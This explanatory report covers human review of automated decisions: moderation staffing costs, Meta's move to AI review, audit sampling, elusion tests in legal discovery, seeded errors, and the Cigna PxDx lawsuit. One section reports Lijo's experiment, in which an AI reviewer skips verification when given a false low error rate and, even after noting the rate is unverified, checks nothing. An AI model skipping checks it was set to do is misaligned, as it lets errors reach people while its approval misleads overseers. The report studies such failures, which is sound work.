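The researchers then tested whether AI could do the job alone. No system, including GPT-5.1 from late 2025, could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. Newer models may do better, but the trained labellers agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how well any system could match them.

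Simpler classifiers were useful for ranking, since about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Even among those high-scoring tweets, only roughly one in 22 would be hateful. A moderator who left all of them up would be about 95% accurate, which is enough to meet the target in Turkey.

To estimate the cost of human review, Tonneau and colleagues simulated a team that works down the ranking:

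tweets reviewed per day = M × r × h / k

M is the number of moderators, r is how many tweets each reviews per hour, h is hours worked per day and k is how many people review each tweet. With r set at 100, based on Barrett's figures, h at 8 and k at 3, each moderator adds about 267 fully reviewed tweets a day. Exposure was measured by the likes, replies and shares a tweet got in its first ten minutes, on the assumption that review would prevent all of that engagement with any hateful tweet it covered.

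| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Moderators, all eight languages | Cost, English only | Cost, all eight languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 1.3% of revenue | 7.9% of revenue |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 8.2% | 16.6% |

With the staffing Twitter reported in 2023, the simulated team prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement across six languages, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

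Tonneau and colleagues conclude that a large reduction in exposure is affordable because it would cost much less than the maximum fines. For English, it would cost 1.3% of revenue, while UK law allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover. For German, it would cost about $21 million, less than half of the €50 million maximum under German law at the time.

A maximum fine is a poor guide to what a company can afford or will choose to spend. Companies are more likely to consider the fine they expect, and Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement has lagged. The result is still useful because it shows what a stated amount of review would cost, which the platforms' quotas do not.

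The researchers call their estimate an upper bound, mainly because platforms often use only one reviewer per post. But they leave out management and training costs and assume that the simulated reviewers never miss anything, which makes review look cheaper and more effective than it would be. If each reviewer independently recognised 70% of hateful tweets and two of the three had to agree, they would remove only 78% of the hateful tweets they reviewed, and the reduction in exposure would fall from 80% to about 63%. Reviewers would also need spare time to act before a tweet spreads.

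### How much longer hard posts take

A moderator who reviews 100 tweets an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each, however hard the tweets are to judge. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, measured how decision time varies. The 1,854 participants each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy.

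When only one post in a pair contained a highly offensive slur, people could decide from the slur alone. When both contained the same slur, people had to consider other things, such as the topic and the replies, and took 31% longer. Pairs with no slurs took about 69% longer than pairs in which one post had a racist slur and the other had none.

If hard posts take 31% longer than easy ones, a moderator who gets through 100 easy posts an hour can do about 76 hard ones. Mihalache and Szostak (2025), in *Wellbeing-Centered UX*, point out that automation increasingly handles the straightforward cases and leaves the ambiguous ones to people. A fixed quota therefore gets harder to meet as the software improves.

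The real difference may well be larger, because Davidson's participants had everything they needed on the screen, while a moderator may have to look up a rule or the meaning of a phrase. The participants chose between two posts, which is a different task from judging one, and the experiment measured time rather than accuracy because the choices had no single right answer.

Davidson gave the same pairs to six AI models that write out their reasoning before answering. When both posts contained the same slur, the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer. Davidson suggests that platforms could use reasoning length to identify posts that need human review.

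The length of a model's reasoning looks more promising as a guide to review time for types of post than for individual ones. When Davidson averaged the results for each combination of slurs, the correlation between people's decision times and the length of the models' reasoning was 0.85 to 0.93. For single decisions it was only 0.15 to 0.19, so reasoning length explains less than 4% of the variation in how long people take. A platform could use reasoning length to allow more time for a whole category of posts, but it is a poor guide to how long a particular post will take.

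### Ranking by severity and reach

When moderators can't get through the whole queue, the order of the queue determines which posts a person reviews. Meta ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break a rule. This follows the usual principle of reviewing where it prevents the most harm, and uses the speed of sharing to estimate how many people a post will reach.

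In Tonneau and colleagues' sample, 11% of the hateful tweets received 80% of the early engagement with hate, which is why preventing 80% of engagement costs about half as much as reviewing 80% of hateful tweets.

Their simulation ranked tweets with this formula:

score = hatefulness × log(1 + early engagement)

The logarithm stops a few viral tweets from dominating the queue. But a tweet with no early engagement scores zero, however hateful it is, and two-thirds of the hateful tweets had none. A death threat that only its target has read would rank below a mildly rude joke with one like. Meta also counts severity, which may prevent this, but it doesn't say how much weight each factor gets. A separate queue for threats would be safer.

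Ranking also gives low priority to harmless posts that software removes by mistake, especially when few people would have seen them. A Facebook manager told VentureBeat that the company expected to use more automation for less severe violations that weren't spreading quickly. Mistaken removals matter to the people who wrote the posts, and an appeal may be their only way to reach a human reviewer.

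Ranking quality also depends on the language. The best classifier Tonneau and colleagues tested ranked hate far less accurately in Turkish than in French, although hate was about equally common in both samples. Moderators working in Turkish would need to read much further down the list to find the same share of the hate.

### Distressing material and the length of the working day

Moderators who look at violent or abusive material all day face some risk to their health. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors and a smaller group in the United States. In both groups, about 26% had scores suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42% and 49% had scores suggesting depression. The participants were volunteers, so the rates among all moderators could differ.

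Stress and coping habits also predicted symptoms, and a poor workplace culture was associated with more depression, so a slower pace alone probably wouldn't solve the problem. Still, Gauthier and colleagues recommend limiting daily exposure, which reduces review capacity. Digital Trends reported in 2020 that YouTube's moderators could review content for no more than five hours a day. At 100 items an hour, a moderator would review 500 items in five hours, compared with 800 in eight.

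The hate speech simulation assumed eight hours of reviewing a day. If moderators reviewed for five hours on the same daily pay, the cost for all eight languages would rise from 7.9% of revenue to 12.6%, which is more than the maximum UK fine. For English alone, the cost would rise from 1.3% to 2.1%, so English review would still be affordable with a humane limit on hours.

Breaks are of limited use if the quota stays the same. A moderator who must review 800 items in eight hours has 36 seconds for each, and an extra half-hour break reduces that to about 34. Mihalache and Szostak recommend letting moderators choose when and how long to rest, and suggest that emotionally taxing work may require breaks of 20 minutes or more. Moderators in Turkey told TBIJ that seeing a psychologist used up their break time. Their employer, Telus, says it offers unlimited wellness breaks.

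### Meta's move from contractors to AI

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said it would introduce only systems that had consistently outperformed current methods. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as whether to report someone to the police.

By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, and the company wanted to raise that share to 90% by the end of the year, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Despite the title, the 90% refers to review tasks, not staff. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says the target applies only to some types of content.

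Meta has a reasonable case for using AI in content moderation. In early tests, its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. They can take over repetitive reviews of graphic material and add capacity in any language when needed, which would help where there are far too few moderators. Meta says its language models make 13% fewer errors than people when enforcing its policies and catch 10% more violations.

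These results come from Meta's own tests, and an improvement of 13% is modest. If human moderators are wrong 10% of the time, as Facebook once reported, the models would be wrong 8.7% of the time. The comparison also depends on how long the moderators had to review each post. A model that outperforms moderators who have 30 seconds per post may not outperform moderators who have three minutes.

Meta compares the models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so accuracy still partly means agreement with an auditor. The Decoder reports that the models were also trained on past human decisions, so they may reproduce habits that quotas encouraged in reviewers.

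One Meta insider said the models still remove or hide harmless posts, and that there is too little oversight for such a rapid change. Tonneau and colleagues argue that moderation without human review leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech. Their evidence is relevant but isn't conclusive, because they tested publicly available systems, not Meta's.

The loss of trained reviewers may be hard to reverse. In April 2026, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which said more than 1,100 people would lose their jobs, according to Africanews' *1,100 Kenyan workers face lay off as Meta ends contract with Sama* (2026). Meta said Sama had not met its standards. In 2025, Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona after its contract with Meta ended, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

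Cutting reviewers in proportion to the posts AI takes over would leave too few. If AI handles 90% of posts and each remaining post takes 31% longer to review than the old average, reviewers still have about 13% of the original work. A company that kept only 10% of its reviewers would have a coverage ratio of 0.76, even before assigning anyone to check the AI's decisions.

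## Checking samples and testing the reviewers

If AI handles 90% of a platform's posts, someone still has to find out how many of its decisions are wrong, but nobody can check them all. Reviewers usually estimate the overall error rate by thoroughly checking a random selection of outputs, called an *audit sample*.

Overloaded review teams face a similar choice. The four reviewers with 2,400 items a day could glance at every item or check one in five properly. Which option stops more errors depends on what a glance can catch, but a thorough check is nearly always better for estimating how many errors there are. Suppose the team glances at all 2,400 items and corrects 12. The error rate is 0.5% if they caught every error and 5% if they caught one in ten, and the team can't tell which from its records. If they instead check 240 random items carefully and find 12 errors, they can estimate the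 rate at about 5%.

A few thorough checks also do more good when the same fault recurs. Suppose the AI system quotes an old refund policy in 1% of letters, or 24 a day, and a reviewer can notice only by opening the current policy. Someone who checks 100 random letters a day against the policy has a 63% chance of finding the fault on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. Correcting the system's instructions then prevents all 24 errors a day.

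In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI that writes and tests software, Ghanem (2026) proposes that at high volume, auditing a sample catches more than asking people to approve every action. Ghanem has not tested this hypothesis, and it applies only to actions with limited consequences. An audit of one item in fifty finds at most 2% of individual errors, so it can catch more of them than approval does only if approvers miss almost all of them. The hypothesis is more plausible when each finding leads to a fix.

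### The rule of three

If a random sample of n items contains no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A random sample of 300 items with no errors therefore supports a claim that the error rate is below about 1%.

The rule comes from calculating how likely a bad system is to pass. If a system gets a share p of its outputs wrong, the chance that n random outputs are all correct is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so a system with an error rate of 1% or more would pass the test less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

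The limit rises if the auditor finds any errors:

| Items checked | No errors found | 1 error found | 3 errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Under 3.0% | Under 4.7% | Under 7.6% |
| 300 | Under 1.0% | Under 1.6% | Under 2.6% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.3% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.8% |
| 3,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.16% | Under 0.26% |

A sample of 300 gives about as precise an estimate of the error rate for 10 million outputs as for 10,000. But an error rate under 1% could still mean almost 500 wrong letters a month if 50,000 are sent. Auditing 300 letters would stop very few of these errors, because it covers only 0.6% of the letters and often happens after customers have read them. Payments and deletions therefore still need review before they are carried out.

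The rule holds only if a computer picks the items at random and the auditor decides on n in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until the result looks good will usually get a good result. The system also has to stay the same, so a clean sample from before a model update is weak evidence about the new version.

If the auditor recognises only 80% of errors, 300 clean items support only the claim that the error rate is under 1.25%. A weak audit can make reviewers look much more accurate than they are, as it does in cervical screening. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, most US laboratories report that their screeners find well over 95% of abnormal slides, based on rechecks of slides the screeners called normal. In large blinded studies, the figure is around 80%. The rechecks catch only about 30% of the missed slides when mild abnormalities are counted,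 and none when only more serious ones are.

Suppose the screeners find 80 of 100 abnormal slides and the recheck finds 30% of the other 20. The laboratory then knows of 86 abnormal slides and reports a detection rate of 93% (80 of 86). For serious abnormalities, it would report 100%.

Laboratories in Canada and the UK sometimes have the second person look at the slides before the main reviewer does, rather than after. The laboratory can then use the abnormal slides to work out how many errors the second person misses, and correct for it. A team that audits drafted letters could borrow part of this idea by having auditors judge each letter before they see the reviewer's decision.

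### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection. This works badly for small groups. In the office that receives 10,000 items a day, of which 1,000 are appeals, a random sample of 300 contains about 30 appeals. If all 30 were handled correctly, the office can say only that fewer than 10% of appeals are handled incorrectly.

A *stratified* sample draws from each group separately. With 300 appeals and 300 routine items, the office could support a claim of "under 1%" for each group.

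A *risk-weighted* sample takes a larger share of the items where an error would do more harm. The auditor then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose the office checks 1% of routine items and 20% of appeals. It finds one error among 90 routine items, which represents about 100 errors, and six among 200 appeals, which represent about 30. The estimated total is 130 errors in 10,000 items, or 1.3%. Dividing the seven errors found by the 290 items checked would give 2.4%, nearly twice as high.

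Both methods rely on the labels that define the groups. If 9,000 items labelled routine include 30 misrouted appeals, a sample of 300 of those items will contain one misrouted appeal on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none.

### Legal document review

Lawyers have argued about audit samples for years, because a party to a lawsuit must often search a huge collection of documents and hand over the relevant ones, and the other side can't see what that party left out.

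*AI implementation 03* (Jones, Bourke and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with ten legal issues in which the Australian law firm Clayton Utz had five working days for the first review of 34,000 documents. People read about 60 documents an hour, so they would have needed about 567 hours. The AI system processed 6,800 an hour and finished in about five hours.

The system was 113 times as fast as one person, but the whole job still took a quarter of the usual time and cost. This was because people wrote and tested the instructions and reviewed every document the AI marked relevant or borderline. They checked the AI's rejections with tests before the review and with analysis after it. Jones and colleagues call the results accurate but don't estimate how many relevant documents the AI missed.

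The standard way to estimate this is an *elusion test*, in which lawyers read a random sample of the rejected documents. Favro ruled on one such test in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* in July 2023, as the court-appointed official in a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL. Deal Genius had sampled 2,397 of its 662,502 rejected documents and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. That rate suggests about 530 missed documents in the full pile, but because the sample contained only two, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

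A later keyword search turned up 28 more documents, all relevant and none of them in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the test and ordered a further search. The order seems sensible, but the 28 documents are weak evidence that the sample was faulty, because a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 90% of the time. The test had correctly indicated that the pile probably held hundreds of relevant documents, but it couldn't identify the ones outside the sample.

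The low percentage is also easy to misread. Favro mentions 2% as a benchmark that parties might agree on, but 2% of this pile would be over 13,000 documents.

#### A perfect score for a review that missed a third

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. In one, a 24-person team worked with software that learned from their decisions and chose what they should read next. In the other, a generative AI tool judged every document. The team's review took about 1,123 hours, and the AI review took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time.

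The team's software reported that the review had found 100% of the relevant documents, based on a sample of the documents it had set aside. An expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection without knowing the results of either review. By that measure, the team had found 64% of the relevant documents and the AI had found 88%.

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, a professional body for legal document specialists, quotes Redgrave's explanation that the sample covered only documents the software had rejected. When a person wrongly marked a relevant document as irrelevant, the document went into a separate group that the test did not sample, and the software learned from the incorrect label.

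ACEDS shows how large the effect can be with an invented collection of five million documents:

| | Reviewers marked relevant | Reviewers marked irrelevant | Nobody reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant in the pile | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Someone who sampled only the unreviewed pile would conclude that the review had found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. Samples from all three piles give 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%. Two US courts have required parties to sample all three. Similarly, an organisation that audits only the outputs its AI approved without human review never measures the errors its reviewers let through.

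In *Results Are In*, one of the Redgrave researchers reports that the elusion rates in Keeling were 1% for the AI and 3% for the team. The team's 3% is a poor result because only 7.3% of the sampled documents were relevant, so a review that rejected everything would have had an elusion rate of 7.3%.

#### When the auditor is wrong

All of these percentages treat the expert as correct. After the blind review, the researchers showed him the AI's reasoning on 151 documents that he had rejected and the AI had accepted, and he changed his mind on ten. Cameron calculates in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron also points out that nobody tested whether the AI's reasoning could also lead the expert to reject a document he had accepted, or whether his ten changes were corrections or the AI had merely persuaded him.

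Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found a much smaller difference between the two reviews. The team's 64% counted only documents that both the software and a person had accepted, while the AI's 88% counted everything the AI flagged. If the same people had filtered the AI's results, the AI would have scored 59.5%. Without the human filter, the team's software would have scored 97.2%, but it would have required an amount of reading that Cormack and Grossman consider disproportionate.

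The expert also found only 73 relevant documents among the 1,000, so the true share of relevant documents the team found could be anywhere from 52% to 75%. The team rejected 34% of the documents the expert called relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the team called relevant, so some of the team's misses may have been borderline documents. An organisation can have a second auditor independently check part of the sample to find out how much its audit depends on one person's judgement.

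### When can an organisation skip review?

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, sets out a rule for when checking AI drafts stops being worthwhile. The threshold is

q† = t/(c − R)

where t is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, c is the time an escaped error costs later, and R is the time it takes to repair an error found during review. If the system's error rate is below q†, a check costs more than it saves. This is nearly the same threshold as Bartolucci and Vivo's, except that it subtracts the repair.

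Lijo's example assumes that finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and dealing with an escaped one takes 600. The threshold error rate, q†, is therefore 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. To show that its error rate is that low, the organisation needs about 3/q† audits with no errors, by the rule of three. In this case, auditors must thoroughly check 352 drafts and find them all correct. If they find one error, they need about 560 drafts in total.

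The number of audits needed grows with the harm an escaped error would do. If an error wastes 500 hours instead of ten, the threshold falls to 0.017% and the organisation needs about 18,000 clean audits. For outputs that could injure someone, sampling will rarely justify skipping review, however good the system is.

#### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo also tested how a reviewer responds to what it is told about the error rate. The reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs with nine financial figures for three companies, and it could look up each figure in the companies' filings. The instructions said that each lookup would take 3 minutes and each missed error would waste 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

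Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the values given in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of harm.

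The stated error rate of 3% was below the 4.5% threshold, so the reviewing model responded reasonably to false information when it skipped the check. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

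The experiment tested one model on one kind of brief, and Lijo says it shows nothing directly about people, who aren't usually told what each error costs. But it suggests that anyone who tells an AI reviewer how reliable the drafts are should take the figure from a recent audit. In a separate set of 140 briefs without planted errors, the drafting model made no mistakes. That puts its error rate below 2.1%, so by Lijo's rule the organisation could have skipped review of those briefs.

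### Planting known errors

An audit shows how often the AI is wrong. An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by placing known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in the queue, much as airport software inserts simulated threats among real bags.

If reviewers catch 26 of 40 seeded errors, their detection rate is 65%, give or take 15 percentage points. The margin comes from

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/40) = 0.148

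Halving the margin of error takes four times as many seeded errors. Forty are enough for a rough idea of a team's performance, but not for ranking its members. If one reviewer catches 65% of 40 and another catches 75%, the difference could easily be chance.

The result also depends on which errors someone plants, so a manager who wants a good score can plant typos. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors in scientific papers. The first versions were so basic that AI systems caught them all immediately. Making realistic errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, so that a reviewer had to notice something important was missing. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures that came from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but between 44% and 67% of the other kinds.

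Errors that reviewers missed and that audits or complaints later revealed make better test material. Tests using them can still overstate the share of errors reviewers normally catch if the organisation plants too many, because people find more errors when errors are common. If 1,000 letters contain two real errors, adding 20 seeded ones would make errors about 11 times as common as reviewers normally see.

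Reviewers can also learn to spot the tests. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, showed that online workers can work out which tasks are likely to be tests by pooling what they know, because the supply of test items is limited. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets confidential and changing them regularly.

#### Is it fair to test people secretly?

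Reviewers who discover they were secretly tested have good reason to feel deceived. Telling them that some items are tests, without saying which ones, is fairer and doesn't spoil the measurement. It may make them more alert, but if they can't tell the tests from the rest, they will be more alert to real errors too.

If a reviewer misses a seeded error, the organisation has to stop it before it reaches a customer. It should also consider how seeded items could affect reviewers and their colleagues. A fake message from a suicidal customer could distress the reviewer and send colleagues looking for someone who doesn't exist. Every seeded violent video adds to the violence that content moderators have to watch.

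The hardest question is how to treat reviewers who score badly. If a reviewer has 36 seconds for an item that needs 3 minutes, a missed error is mainly evidence that the quota is too high. Disciplining the reviewer would hide that and encourage people to warn each other about the tests. It seems fairer and more informative to use the results to set workloads first, and to look at individuals only after the pace is reasonable.

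Reviewers can also be tested openly. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested several standard ways to improve the work of people who draw boxes around objects in images. The only one that helped was showing workers openly marked test items and giving them regular feedback on their accuracy. Open tests can't measure ordinary vigilance, because people try harder when they know they're being tested, but they can teach reviewers what they tend to miss.

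### What override rates can show

The review software already records each change, so the override rate requires no extra data collection, but it becomes useful only alongside an audit. If an audit finds errors in 4% of drafts before review, and reviewers change 0.5% of drafts, the reviewers catch at most one error in eight. The true figure is probably lower, since some changes only improve the style or spoil a correct draft.

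An override rate that matches the error rate would not prove that reviewers are catching the errors. Reviewers who change 4% of drafts may be changing the wrong drafts, or the wrong part of a draft, like the physicians who edited a draft but left its error in the message they sent to the patient.

Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate is not really reviewing. That conclusion is only sound if the person has reviewed enough items. If 4% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who has approved 75 in a row without a change has probably missed an error. If 0.2% are wrong, it takes about 1,500 approvals in a row to conclude the same. Both numbers come from applying the rule of three in reverse. If the error rate is p, a set of 3/p items very likely contains at least one error.

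Once a manager sets a target for overrides, reviewers can meet it with trivial edits, such as changing commas. It helps to record why a reviewer made each change and to count corrections of fact separately.

### Time logs

Review software can also record when a reviewer opens and approves each item. The average time between the two gives little information by itself, as with handle time in customer service.

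The share of approvals made faster than anyone could read the item is more informative. A 160-word reply takes about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, so approving it in 8 seconds is probably too fast, even for someone who skims. A reviewer may have good reason to approve a few items this quickly, for example if they know a standard letter by heart, so a sudden rise in the share matters more than any single case.

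A narrow spread of review times is another warning sign. If items range from one-line confirmations to disputes over three invoices and a reviewer spends 50 to 60 seconds on nearly all of them, the reviewer is probably pacing the work to meet the quota.

The most useful comparison is between review time and item complexity. In the earlier example, easy items need 2 minutes and hard ones need 12. If the log shows an average of 2.8 minutes for easy items and 4 for hard ones, the team is rushing the hard items, even though its overall average may look fine. The box-drawing study also found that workers were less accurate on images that needed more effort.

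Time logs can overstate or understate how long a reviewer spent on an output. A window may stay open while the reviewer answers the phone. A reviewer may also read ten related letters together and then approve them all within a minute, which looks like ten careless approvals. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can wait it out while doing something else.

A log of what reviewers open is harder to misread. In Lijo's experiment, every escaped error came from a review in which the model never looked up a line that would have exposed the error. A company could record whether the reviewer opened the customer's account before approving a refund. A reviewer might open the account without reading it, but one who never opened it can't have checked the amount.

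### How the results should change the volume

When the detection rate is 65%, a manager needs to look at the errors reviewers missed and the logs for those items to decide what to change. If most of the misses are in hard items that got 4 minutes instead of 12, reviewers need more time for those items. If they had enough time and opened the right record but still missed the error, slowing the queue probably won't help. They may need the rules explained, or the items may belong with a specialist.

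A team with 1,440 minutes a day can review 480 items if each takes 3 minutes, but only 360 if each takes 4. To deal with the other 120, the organisation has to decide whether to hire reviewers, produce fewer drafts, let items wait or move some of them to another review tier.

Audit results can show which items to move to lighter review. Suppose 432 of the 480 items are easy, low-consequence replies, and auditors have checked 600 such replies without finding an error. The error rate for these replies is then probably below 0.5%, which is under the threshold in Lijo's example. If the team reviews only a random fifth of them, it saves about 690 minutes a day, enough for 14 extra minutes on each of the 48 hard items. A short message about a medicine dose should stay in full review, however easy it is to read.

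Managers should be slow to react to small changes in the scores. To show reliably that a lighter workload has raised detection from 65% to 80%, a team needs about 135 seeded errors before the change and 135 after it. Monthly scores based on 40 seeded errors will vary considerably by chance, so a manager who adjusts the quota each time will mostly be responding to random variation. It also helps if someone outside the team chooses the seeded errors and runs the audits, because a manager under pressure to raise volume has a reason to want a flattering result.

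Reviewers need to keep sampling items that no longer get full review, because a model update or a new kind of request can suddenly raise the error rate. The team in the example would check about 86 easy replies a day. If an update pushed the error rate from under 0.5% to 5%, reviewers who catch 90% of errors would find about four on the first day, and the manager could return all the easy replies to full review that evening.

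## When the law treats a fast approval as no review

Some laws require a person to make certain decisions, or give people extra rights when software decides alone. An organisation can break such a law even if a person signed every decision, because the signature may record only a *nominal review*, meaning approval by someone who had no real chance to judge the item.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute concerns Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") handles bills that arrive after treatment. Software checks each bill's procedure and diagnosis codes against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure medically necessary. Cigna automatically pays claims whose codes match and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, to sign the denial.

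In March 2023 ProPublica reported, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which at the average pace would take less than an hour of each working day. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said it took ten seconds to do 50.

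The table shows how many doctors Cigna would have needed to review 300,000 denials more slowly, if each doctor could review attentively for six hours a day over 42 working days.

| Time per denial | Total hours | Doctors needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | Less than 1 |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 | 10 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 20 |
| 3 minutes | 15,000 | 60 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 198 |

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that manually reviewing every denial would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

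Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims without question because reviewing them cost more than it saved. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Paying those claims would have been cheaper than denying them through the ordinary process. A legal duty to review denials properly therefore also makes them more expensive, and an insurer may respond by paying small claims instead of reading more files.

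Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. It said the software covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as vitamin D tests and chemical peels, and that nobody goes without care, since the patient has already had the treatment. On a separate page, Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims the software checks. A doctor's office can also resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code.

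This is a reasonable defence of the software. If the 94% held in those two months of 2022, the software checked about 5 million claims, and most doctors were paid without delay. But it is a weak defence of the medical directors' part. Software can compare two codes without a doctor, whose help is useful for judging whether a particular patient needed the test even though the codes don't match. The evidence for that is usually in the patient's file.

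Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor ordered a vitamin D test. The test found a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and decided the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

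### The lawsuit over PxDx

In July 2023 Cigna members sued in a federal court in California, in Kisting-Leung v. Cigna. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's policies promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director" but that the software made them. The members brought claims for the benefits Cigna had denied, for breach of its duty under the federal law on employer benefits to act in members' interests, and for unfair competition under California law.

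Cigna asked the judge to dismiss the whole case, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed only part of it. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the members had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also removed three of the six members from the other two claims because Cigna had produced evidence that PxDx never handled their bills. A fourth had waited too long to bring the California claim.

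The judge let the claims about how Cigna made its decisions proceed. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions because they approved or rejected each denial. The judge found that Cigna could not reasonably read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On the California claim, he wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

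The members' factual allegations are unproven, though a judge has to assume they are true at this stage. The 1.2-second figure came from ProPublica. Cigna calls it inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) but doesn't give another figure. Cigna also says there that medical directors could look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Time logs can mislead, so the members will need to show what the doctors had on their screens as well as how fast they clicked.

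Nobody has yet ruled in this case that Cigna's reviews were unlawful. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that Cigna members asked a California federal court on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. This appears to be the same case, because the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed 29 October for that request. The two sides proposed to finish their written arguments on the request in March 2027, and the court has set the trial for 30 November 2027.

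### What state laws ask a reviewer to do

California law already required that anyone who refuses care as medically unnecessary be a licensed physician or health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved". The surviving California claim against Cigna is based on this provision.

*California SB 1120* (2024) added rules on software to the same section of the state's health code. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, explains that since January 2025 insurers may not deny, delay or change care based solely on AI, and that a qualified professional must review and decide any such case. The bill also covers algorithms and other software tools, and it requires the professional to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

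This list makes the law easier to enforce than a general demand for human oversight would be. A doctor who never opened the patient's file can't have considered the patient's history, however long the claim stayed on the screen. The section sets deadlines for decisions but no minimum review time.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer denies a claim or an advance request for treatment as medically unnecessary. The director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The governor signed the bill in May 2025. It took effect in July 2026, according to *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) from the Arizona Medical Association, the doctors' group that proposed the bill.

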